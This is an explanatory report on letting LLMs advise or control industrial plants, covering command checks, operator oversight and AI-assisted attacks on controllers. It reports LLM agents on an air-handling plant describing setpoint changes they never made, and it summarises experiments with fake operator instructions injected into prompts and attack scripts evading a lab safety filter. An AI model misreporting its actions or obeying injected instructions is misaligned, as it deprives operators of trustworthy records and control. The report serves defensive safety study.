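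A copy that combines several kinds of data is more useful to an intruder than each kind alone. Readings show how the tank behaves, the control logic shows which conditions shut the inlet, and maintenance records may show that the high-level switch is waiting for repair. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) includes leaks of designs and maintenance logs among the risks of cloud-connected industrial AI, although its LLM examples are illustrations, not real incidents. At one of the gas plants described by Fu and Gabriel, the assistant's map of the control logic has 221,000 entries from seven controllers. The map helps engineers trace the cause of a shutdown, and could equally help an intruder find out how to cause or prevent one.

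Attackers have reportedly already used stolen control programs. According to *CISA and FBI Warn That Malware-Free Cyber Attacks Are Hijacking PLCs*, by swIDch, a US government advisory updated in July 2026 describes intruders who copied PLC project files, disabled shutdown and alarm logic in them, and loaded them back. swIDch sells security products, and its summary is no substitute for the advisory. The intruders also needed access to the controllers, which a stolen copy alone would not have given them.

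Keeping the data on site avoids the central copy. Policies at the gas plants require this for engineering and operational data, but limited computing power there restricts the choice of model. A company that does send data out can at least limit what it sends. For the tank, a model that forecasts demand needs the level and the two flows, but not the controller's program or the repair history of the switch. On WADI, limiting the data an attacker could read made the attack less effective but did not stop it. An attacker who could change only the sensors of one PLC reduced recall to 0.36 when the concealment network could read all the sensors, and to 0.45 when it could read only those of that PLC.

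## Can a check outside the model keep its commands safe?

A company that lets a model write setpoints can put a command check between the model and the plant. The check is ordinary software that allows or blocks each proposed command, and it should work even if the model is wrong or an attacker has taken it over. Researchers have tried checks that need different amounts of information. Fixed limits need only the command and the ones before it. Rules about the plant's state also need current measurements, and a simulation needs a mathematical model of the plant as well.

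### A simple controller behind a complex one

Putting a check outside the controller is an older idea than LLMs. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the equipment in normal operation. If a monitor detects signs that the process is about to cross a safety limit, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version in which engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, so that safety does not depend on the complex controller. The backup can be as simple as the predefined manoeuvre in the automatic system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, which rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

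For the tank, the model would be the complex controller, and a fixed setpoint of 3.0 metres would be the backup. Suppose the model may choose setpoints up to 3.8 metres, but the monitor restores 3.0 metres when the water reaches 4.2. If the outlet closes while the setpoint is 3.8, the water rises to 4.2 metres and the setpoint drops to 3.0. The water is then more than a metre above the setpoint, so the ordinary controller shuts the inlet completely while the water is still 30 centimetres below the high-level switch. Without the monitor, the setpoint would have to stay below 3.5 metres. Simplex gives the model more freedom, but only if the backup can still make the process safe when it takes over, and restoring the old setpoint would not help if the inlet valve had stuck open.

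*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. Engineers can therefore use a backup that works well but is hard to verify, such as a neural network. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands.

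Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which uses a water tank as an example, the shield can come before the learner and give it only safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and replace only the unsafe actions it chooses. Both versions rely on a simplified model of the process, so the protection depends on how accurate that model is.

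### Fixed limits on a working plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let LLM agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies a test chamber with very dry air, like that of an industrial dry room, and a PLC runs its commercial equipment. The agents had a single path for writing to it. Before each change, software outside the model checked in this order:

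- whether the agent may change this setpoint in the current run
- whether the new value is in the permitted range
- whether a person has recently changed something in the plant
- whether the change respects the absolute limits, the maximum step, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time between changes

If a command passed, the software wrote the value and read it back. It logged every command, including those it refused.

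In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a given band. In six others, it had to raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C. Each run allowed changes to only one setpoint. The agent knew only the goal, so it had to learn from the refusals which setpoint it could change and within what limits.

The check refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The agents would probably have made fewer such requests if they had known the limits. Many of the refused requests were also reasonable. Eleven were to change the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature.

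The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air temperature, so the cumulative limit of 3 °C allowed a rise of about half a degree. This was enough to enter the band, which began at 0.3 °C, but not to reach its centre. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting increases after it had reached the limit.

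The agents' reports were much less reliable than the check. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one, the agent sent no command for more than three hours while its messages described five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back. Joo and Kim conclude that the check's log should be the record of what happened, rather than the agent's account.

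The experiment is good evidence that fixed limits can contain a mistaken agent when it controls one slow-moving quantity. It provides less evidence about the rest of the write path. Nobody else changed a setpoint during the runs, so the rule about recent human action was never triggered. The check also covers only the agent's path. In an earlier incident in the plant's records, a series of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server, and a check on the agent would not have stopped them.

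A command can also pass every check and still be wrong for the product. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM wrote recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers. The machine's control software enforced the agent's permissions and applied the same interlocks to the agent as to human operators. The first mirror's layer spacing was still 20% off target, because the safety software had no model of the coating process. Two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79%.

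Penkov and colleagues also found that the machine could accept a command without carrying it out. It silently discarded one form of command, so the program sending it treated a power supply as on when it was off. Reading the value back, as in the dry-room plant, would catch many such cases.

### Fixed priorities between agents

Engineers can also decide in advance which controller takes priority when controllers conflict. *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) gives each control loop its own LLM agent and combines the agents' outputs with selectors, which are standard in process control. A MIN selector passes on the smallest of its inputs, and a MAX selector passes on the largest.

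For the tank, one agent could propose an inlet valve opening that meets demand, and another could propose one that keeps the level below a limit. If they propose 80% and 20%, a MIN selector opens the valve to 20%. The first agent can never open the valve further than the second allows, whatever text it produces.

Nogueira and Skogestad tried the method on the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days, with a 7-billion-parameter model that acted every five minutes. Fixed selectors make the outcome of every conflict between agents predictable, but they do not check whether the proposed values are sensible. For example, if the agent that protects the tank from overfilling wrongly proposes 90% and the other agent proposes 80%, the selector outputs 80%.

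### Rules over the state of the plant

Fixed limits don't change with the state of the plant, but Taukoor and colleagues showed that a command's safety can depend on that state. A rule for the tank might therefore allow setpoints above 3.4 metres only while the outlet is open. The check would also have to lower the setpoint if the outlet later closed.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, go beyond the physical state. Their framework requires a model to submit each proposed action together with its diagnosis and evidence, and then asks five questions:

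| Test | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Record | The proposal is complete and refers to real equipment |
| Evidence | The measurements it cites exist, are current and support the decision |
| Hazard | It deals with the danger that matters in this situation |
| Permission | The model has the authority to act, and the action follows procedure |
| Consequences | The predicted effect on the process is acceptable |

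The action is inadmissible if it fails any of them, however well it does on the others. Misra and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the action because a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong action. For example, it may recognise that a reactor has lost its cooling, but then base its response on a suspect flow meter or skip a mandatory step. A model that has not found the cause may still act correctly by asking a person to verify a reading.

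*ADMITBench* includes rules for two example processes, a reactor and a distillation column, but it has no separate set of adversarial cases and reports no results for any model. Engineers write the rules, so a missing procedure or a wrong limit would cause wrong verdicts every time.

### Simulating a command before execution

Writing a rule for every combination of states is hard in a process with many connected variables. A check can instead use a simulation to predict what a command would do. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested such a check on a simulated distillation column that separates two liquids. The top product should contain 99% of the lighter liquid and the bottom product 1%.

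Every five minutes, the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed setpoints for both compositions. A conventional lower-level controller adjusted the flows to reach them using model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a mathematical model of the process. Before each change, the check copied the column's current state and simulated the next 30 minutes with the proposed setpoints. It tested the result against nine constraints on product purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and valve range. If the simulated column broke a constraint, the check blocked the proposal and kept the last setpoints it had accepted.

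Rosenthal measured performance by the integral of the absolute error (IAE), which adds up the distance from the specification over time:

IAE = ∫ |composition − specification| dt

A composition that is off by 0.01, or one percentage point, for an hour has an IAE of 0.6. Lower values are better. The next table compares MPC alone with the LLM and no check, over 16 operating points. The figures are the IAE that 95% of runs stayed below:

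| Task | MPC alone | LLM above MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the column to its target from a different starting point | 162 | 59 |
| Keep it on target despite a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The LLM was almost three times better than MPC at reaching a target but ten times worse at staying there. However, about half of its runs on the first task did not finish, and Rosenthal did not compare it with more advanced forms of MPC that adapt to different operating points. A second language model finished only 33 of 800 runs on that task. It was also worse than MPC at handling disturbances, but only by a factor of about two.

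Many of DeepSeek's worst results had the same cause. When a disturbance moved the column off target, the LLM sometimes treated the new state as its target and followed it further and further away. At one operating point, this happened in six of ten runs:

| Version | Median IAE | Worst IAE |
|---|---|---|
| LLM without the check | 6.40 | 11.46 |
| LLM with the check | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LLM without the check, but with a clearer instruction | 0.13 | 0.13 |

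The check reduced the worst error by more than 90%, from an IAE of 11.46 to 0.77. In a one-hour run, that means the average deviation fell from 19 percentage points to 1.3. Adding one instruction to the prompt worked even better, because the error arose from the original prompt not making clear that the LLM should hold the operator's specification.

The check could not prevent the drift from starting because each early proposal moved the setpoints only a little, and the next 30 minutes looked safe. By the time a proposal failed, the last accepted setpoints had already drifted. The check restored those setpoints, which limited the damage but did not bring the column back to its specification. A check that judges one command at a time can miss a harmful sequence, which matters if an attacker chooses the commands.

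In a larger test of 250 runs, the check intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the 99% purity specification was also the upper limit. Model predictive control (MPC) tended to settle slightly above that limit, by at most 0.06 percentage points, and the check counted this as a violation. At one operating point, the check rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, so the column could not operate.

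In 318 of these 590 interventions, the check replaced a harmful proposal with the proper specification. In 221, it replaced the specification with itself, which changed nothing. The other 51 ended the run because there were no earlier setpoints to fall back on. Rosenthal recommends keeping the specification a little inside the limits. The same applies to the tank, because if operators ran it at the highest permitted setpoint, the slightest overshoot could trigger the check.

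A plant also needs a safe response for when the check rejects everything. In the simulations in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a safety system takes over if the agents find no acceptable plan within a time limit.

### Rules and simulation on the same plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared several checks on one simulated plant, where a reactor produces acetone and a column purifies it. The plant has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. In each of 20 scenarios, one to three things went wrong, such as a pump failing or a drum leaking. An LLM agent could then start a spare pump, change a setpoint or reduce production. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

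The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop. "Rules" are the first four tests of *ADMITBench*, and the "LLM judge" is a second call to the same model to review the proposal. In the first column of results, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other columns, it acted only after certain events, such as a new alarm.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
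|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| LLM judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The checks helped most when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly and when the smallest model, Llama, was in control. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without a check but started the spare with the rules in place, so its improvement may not have come from blocking bad actions. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form it had to fill in may have guided it to a usable command. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a leading model might need less help.

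A permitted action can do harm. In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and the agent without a check lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The ordinary controller therefore drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the simulation check, lower production and a changed temperature setpoint kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

The rules also had gaps. In a separate test, a program submitted 20 prepared proposals that were meant to be inadmissible. The rules blocked 12, including attempts to bypass a safety function and requests for emergency cooling without the required evidence, but let the other eight through.

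Simulation also takes time. With GPT-5 nano, a decision took 8 seconds without a check, 28 with rules and 118 with simulation. With Qwen3 on a local computer, a decision with simulation took 336 seconds. The simulated plant was paused while the agent and the check worked, but a real plant would keep running. The tank's operators may have only 300 seconds before the water reaches the switch.

### When the reading is false

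All of these checks depend on information about the plant, except for the simplest limits, and even those assume that the controller can measure what it controls. Suppose the tank's PLC accepts setpoints from 2 to 4 metres and allows them to change by at most half a metre an hour. While the outlet is open, this keeps the water at least half a metre below the switch. (Only the stricter limit of 3.4 metres also allows for a closed outlet.)

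If the level sensor reads 0.6 metres too low, a permitted setpoint of 4.0 metres corresponds to a true level of 4.6 metres. The water reaches the switch when the screen shows 3.9 metres. Starting from a reading of 3.0 metres, the model can raise the water to the switch in less than two hours with changes that are all within the limits.

More elaborate checks fail for the same reason. A rule that requires an open outlet is satisfied because the outlet is open. A simulation that starts from the recorded level predicts 4.0 metres. A Simplex monitor set to act at 4.2 metres would not act until the true level reached 4.8 metres, well above the switch.

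The flow meters can reveal a drifting sensor, but not an error that has stopped growing. A sensor that always reads 0.6 metres low still shows every change correctly, so its readings match the flows.

An accurate sensor gives the same reading at a true level of 4.0 metres as the faulty one gives at 4.6 metres, so even a check with a better algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart without other information about the level.

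Few experiments have tested a command check under such conditions:

| Check | Where | False measurements | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kim: fixed limits | Real air-handling plant | None reported | None |
| Penkov and colleagues: permissions and interlocks | Real coating machine | None reported | None |
| Rosenthal: simulation | Simulated column | None; the check copied the true state | None |
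| Vyas and Mercangöz: rules, simulation | Simulated acetone plant | A faulty pressure sensor in 5 of 20 scenarios | None; only prepared bad proposals |

The faulty sensor in *OperAItor* resembles the one in the tank. It reads 1.2 bar too low, so a controller that holds the reading at the reactor's normal 3.0 bar would push the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. An interlock turns off the heating at 4.0 bar. However, the simulation check started from the plant's true state, and the interlocks used the true pressure. The experiment therefore shows how agents cope with a false reading when their safeguards have accurate data, but not what happens when the safeguards receive false data too.

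*SiLR* (2026) tested a command check against attacks in power-grid and building-energy tasks. Some attacks hid a fake operator instruction in the prompt, demanding an aggressive setpoint. Others falsified the observations or tried to stall the agent. None of the 60 attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 6%. The researchers also tested all 558 physically unsafe single actions in the power-grid task. The full check allowed none of them, while a simpler check allowed 258.

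This is encouraging evidence that a good check can stop a model that an attacker has misled, but an attacker may also be able to mislead the check. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), an October study of radio networks, examines whether a Simplex monitor can still decide when to switch if its own inputs are false. It reports no known earlier work on that problem for this architecture. It mentions a method that describes the monitor by its measured rate of missed dangers, but that rate is a poor guide to a deliberate attack, as is the failure rate of the tank's switch.

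The best example of an attack on the check's own software comes from a physics laboratory. Penkov and colleagues report that another group let LLMs write control code for a trapped-ion experiment and ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own safety filter. The attacks showed that the filter's static stage could be evaded, although the filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a control test. No comparable test on an industrial plant appears to have been published by early December 2026.

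A company can allow for false readings by widening the safety margin, but this quickly restricts normal operation. To protect the tank against a closed outlet, the highest setpoint must be at least 1 metre below the switch. If the sensor may also read 0.6 metres too low, the limit falls to 4.5 − 1.0 − 0.6 = 2.9 metres, which is below the tank's normal level.

A second, independent level sensor is more practical. The check can block all increases whenever the two readings differ by more than 10 centimetres. If at least one sensor is accurate, the other can be wrong by at most 10 centimetres before the check blocks increases, so the limit can be 4.5 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 3.4 metres. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to falsify both sensors in the same way.

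The check also needs protection. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex to defend against malware and puts the monitor and backup controller on a separate chip, because an attacker can reprogram even a trusted controller, as Stuxnet did. For the tank, that chip would also need its own connection to the second sensor, because an attacker who controlled the PLC could falsify any reading that passed through it.

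## Can operators catch a wrong recommendation in time?

An operator may still stop a bad setpoint that gets past every software check, and CISA and its partners rely on this in much of their guidance. But supervising a model involves three tasks, and an operator can be good at one and bad at another: judging the model's recommendations in advisory use, noticing that it has gone wrong in closed-loop use, and running the plant without it when it stops.

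Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, can make operators worse at judging recommendations and noticing problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the automation did not flag.

### Advance warning at a refinery

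In October 2024, TotalEnergies and Honeywell began piloting Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The assistant advises the operators of a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, presented the results in June 2026, and Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reported on the talk.

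A dip in steam pressure can stop the coker's compressors, shut the unit down and force the refinery to burn off gas. Operators can cut the steam to less important equipment, but they have little time to decide. The assistant predicted these dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before.

| Prediction | Reported accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dips in steam pressure | "increased by 85%" | Operators acted on at least two alerts |
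| Level in the coke drums | 75% | TotalEnergies dropped it, because switching drums also depends on conditions outside the model |
| When to clean coke out of the heater tubes | About 75% | The results closely matched operators' experience |

The 85% is an increase in accuracy, not the accuracy itself. An 85% increase from 40% would give 74%, and from 50% it would give 92.5%. Control Global doesn't give the starting value or the method of measurement, and it doesn't explain the two figures of 75% either. "Accuracy" could mean the share of dips that the model predicted, the share of alerts that were genuine, or the share of all predictions that were correct. The last is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events, because if a dip follows one check in a thousand, a model that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time.

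The steam predictions ran for about a year. Klein considers the two alerts proof that operators can use the system in real time. Those alerts are good evidence that advance warning can help, but without the total number of alerts, nobody outside the refinery can tell how many were false or how many the operators ignored. The pilot also did not test whether operators would reject a wrong prediction.

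Since January 2026, the assistant has also suggested responses to alarms, using records of past events. It covers more than 300 of the coker's measurement points, and TotalEnergies specialists checked and approved the guidance. Klein says less experienced operators benefit most. Specialists who have time to think now make part of the judgement in advance, but an operator in a hurry still has to decide whether the guidance fits the situation.

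### How many alarms are real

A detector that checks a plant every minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of them, operators get about 14 false alarms a day. Suppose that a real event happens once in 100 days and the detector catches it 90% of the time, with one alarm per event:

| False alarms per check | False alarms in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
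| 1 in 100 | 1,440 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 144 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 38% |

At the 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real, so an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right. Even at one false alarm in 100,000 checks, most alarms would be false.

The detector could wait for three suspicious checks in a row before it raises an alarm. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from one in a hundred to one in a million. In practice they often come in groups, because a noisy sensor tends to stay noisy. Waiting also takes two minutes, when the tank's operator may have only five.

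Showing how serious an alarm is may help. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*, students ran a simplified plant simulation with two-state and three-state alarms. They performed better with the three-state alarms and trusted them more.

### When the advice is right

Most experiments with control-room advice measure how much good advice helps. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They split them into four groups of 23. One had basic equipment, one also had prioritised alarms, one had on-screen procedures as well, and one had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. After exclusions, each of the last two groups had 21 people:

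| Fault | Difficulty | What AI support changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Medium | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, safer outcomes |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | High | No clear improvement; operators acknowledged more alarms |

AI support therefore helped least when operators were under the most pressure. It also did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three faults. During the flood of alarms, the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group without them, so this much simpler aid may have helped more than the AI. But Amazu and colleagues made about thirty comparisons between those two groups, so one or two such differences could be due to chance.

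*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 47 participants from the same project. The study found that AI support reduced participants' perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation, although the project's measures of awareness do not all agree. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators made 25% fewer errors with a support system.

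### When the advice is wrong

The clearest figures on wrong advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
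|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm because it compares wrong advice with correct advice instead of no advice. Unlike someone reading a mammogram, a control room operator can also often watch the process respond and reverse a decision.

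Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Results from students may therefore overstate operators' automation bias, although the radiologists were experts too. No comparable experiment with experienced control-room operators and a current AI adviser appears to have been published by early December 2026.

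The design of the operator's screen may matter as much as whom the company hires. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A company encourages approval if it lets the tank's operator accept a setpoint with one click but requires a written justification to reject it.

An operator may also approve advice without understanding it. Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow quoted in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, likes that an AI adviser can offer several remedies and identify the most profitable one. But Ashcraft worries that less experienced operators will carry out a recommendation without knowing why the problem arose.

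### Two readers of the same false screen

An operator is an independent check on the model only if the operator has information that the model lacks. Suppose the tank's model proposes 20 dangerous setpoints in a year, ten through its own mistakes and ten because the level sensor reads too low. An operator who caught 90% of them, whatever the cause, would let two through. But if the operator compares each setpoint only with the level on the screen, the ten based on the false reading look reasonable. The operator then catches nine of the model's own mistakes and none of the others, so 11 dangerous setpoints reach the controller.

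Real operators have more information than one number, but they rarely suspect an attack. In *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), eight nuclear operators each worked through four simulated faults that could have been either technical failures or cyberattacks. Before the last two, they received a warning about a possible cyber incident. Operators said they suspected an attack in none of the 16 runs before the warning and in four of the 16 after it. All four suspicions came from three people, and with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

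In a separate exercise that Nystad describes, five air traffic controllers saw increasingly strange radar pictures. They did not suspect an attack until the last scenario, in which aircraft jumped back to earlier positions and a message from the intruders appeared on the screen.

Operators can sometimes keep a plant safe without recognising the attack. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, 2019), two licensed operators with 60 years of combined experience completed ten scenarios in a full-scale simulator over three days. In some scenarios, the researchers falsified the displays. The plant stayed safe throughout, partly because its automatic systems sometimes acted before the operators did. The researchers concluded that operators keep a plant safe by following procedures, and that diagnosing the problem is not their main job.

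The nuclear crews that Nystad interviewed take the same approach. They would first assume a technical failure, bring the plant to a safe condition and diagnose the problem later. This works as long as the false data do not lead them to the wrong procedure, a risk that Adams says needs further study. Two operators are too few to show how often crews would succeed.

### Noticing trouble in a closed loop

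With a closed-loop model, the operator has to notice the problem unprompted or wait for an alarm. If the tank's outlet closes and its inlet valve sticks open, an alarm at 4.0 metres sounds after 200 seconds and leaves the operator 100 seconds before the high-level switch acts. An alarm at 3.5 metres would leave 200 seconds. But if the model is allowed to choose setpoints up to 3.4 metres, the lower alarm would also sound after small, harmless overshoots, and operators might learn to ignore it.

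Whether 100 seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to do. Pressing a button that shuts a separate valve takes a few seconds, but finding out why the level is rising, deciding whether the model is to blame and sending someone to the tank take much longer. Operators working with a closed-loop model therefore need a response they can carry out before they know the cause.

### Running the plant by hand

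Operators who are out of practice may struggle even after correctly switching the model off. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored an automated process for years may have become inexperienced again. The oscillation also makes it harder to see whether something else is wrong.

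This can easily happen with the tank. Suppose the level is 2.8 metres and the operator increases the inflow by 4 litres a second. The water rises by 2 millimetres a second and reaches 3.0 metres after 100 seconds. If the operator doesn't look again for three minutes, the level will be 3.16 metres, and closing the valve too far would then send it below the target.

Manual operation also requires enough staff. Before the model took over, the tower at Yokkaichi needed a controller adjustment every 15 minutes. If each adjustment takes 30 seconds, 30 such controllers would keep one person busy around the clock. A company that cut its staff after installing a model might still have the skills for manual operation but too few people to sustain it.

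In the SANS survey, 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, which suggests that few companies are prepared for this. These were respondents' own estimates, not the results of drills, so the true share could be higher or lower. Some of the other 85% might also manage that long with reduced production. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

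### What could help operators

Independent instruments let operators check whether a screen is showing false readings. CISA's examples include vibration or temperature sensors and voltage readings. For the tank, a glass gauge on its side would be enough if someone can reach it in time or point a separate camera at it. The argument for such instruments is strong, but it rests more on reasoning than on experiments, because the studies of nuclear operators did not compare crews with and without them.

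Training has a mixed record. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated process with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later overlooked fewer problems but was just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Drills with missed alarms may therefore teach operators to look for problems the system doesn't report, but not to question its advice.

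*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of doctors' software, notes that by 2017, training people about the bias and prompting them to verify had met with little success. Some people made mistakes even after opening the information that showed the automation was wrong. The study also points out that people rely more on automation when it is more accurate, which makes them less able to catch the mistakes that remain.

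This complicates staged approval, in which a model is given more authority in stages as it proves reliable. ENEOS's operators entered the model's proposals by hand for six months, which produced useful evidence about the model. It produced less evidence about how well the operators would catch a bad proposal, because people who see almost only good proposals get little practice in rejecting bad ones.

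A company could measure this separately by including wrong recommendations in simulator drills, some of them based on false readings, and counting how many the operators reject. It would need many of them, because even if the tank's operators rejected all 20 wrong setpoints in a drill, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. They might miss more on a quiet night shift when nobody has told them to expect a test.

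## Do attackers still lack the knowledge to cause physical harm?

How much a plant must rely on its operators and software checks depends on what attackers can do. Engineers have long assumed that many people can break into a plant's network but few know the process well enough to cause lasting harm. Alspach (2026) notes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that attacking OT has required expertise and effort that often discourage hackers.

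To cause harm at the tank, an intruder would have to find out which of the many numbers stored in its PLC is the level setpoint, and how the PLC communicates, which varies by make. They would also have to allow for the controller, which corrects the valve, and for the high-level switch. Stopping the controllers, as attackers did at the Polish heating plant, takes much less knowledge of the process.

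All three views on a model's authority depend partly on the assumption that few attackers understand the process. If that is true, a model's write access is less dangerous and its limits can be wider. A plant might also settle for security level 2 of ISA/IEC 62443 instead of level 3, which is meant to protect against attackers who know control systems. If an LLM can supply that knowledge, many more attackers will have it.

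Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in early 2026 that attackers are still limited by a lack of process knowledge and test equipment. Test equipment matters because an attacker who practises on the target may break it too early or reveal the attack. The argument does not cover every kind of attack. In *Understanding ICS Malware* (2025), Wylie cautioned that malware built for industrial control systems is a small subset of the threats to them.

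### Attackers who study the process

Some attackers are collecting the knowledge they lack. Dragos's annual report, summarised in Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, found that several state-aligned groups began mapping control loops in 2025. They identified the computers that engineers use to program controllers and copied configuration and alarm files. In February 2026, Dragos described a group that reached such computers at US pipeline operations and looked for the conditions that would shut the process down.

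These findings are compatible with Wylie's argument, since a group that already understood a process would have less reason to steal its alarm files. But they also show that attackers can steal the knowledge they lack. Lee (2026), chief executive of Dragos, which sells security monitoring for OT, adds in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to OT.

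### The advisory of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of an "active threat" to Siemens controllers in the United States. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), they report that attackers were using AI-generated scripts that looked like ordinary monitoring software and could read and change values in the controllers. The targeted models include safety controllers. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools.

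According to the advisory, the attackers are probably studying their targets and improving their techniques to prepare for later disruption. It lists accidents, equipment damage and stopped production as possible results, but does not report that any of these happened. A summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise describes reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

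Other attacks did cause physical disruption in the same period. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that within six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers, two weeks before the advisory.

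The advisory does not attribute the AI-generated scripts to anyone, and there appears to be no public evidence that they caused the disruption at the water utilities. The disruption still weakens the old assumption that attackers lack the knowledge to cause physical harm because, as the security company Forescout points out, attackers did not need sophisticated methods to disrupt exposed controllers at water facilities.

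Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security, told Greig that the activity in the advisory is the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done."

### From changing a value to holding a harmful state

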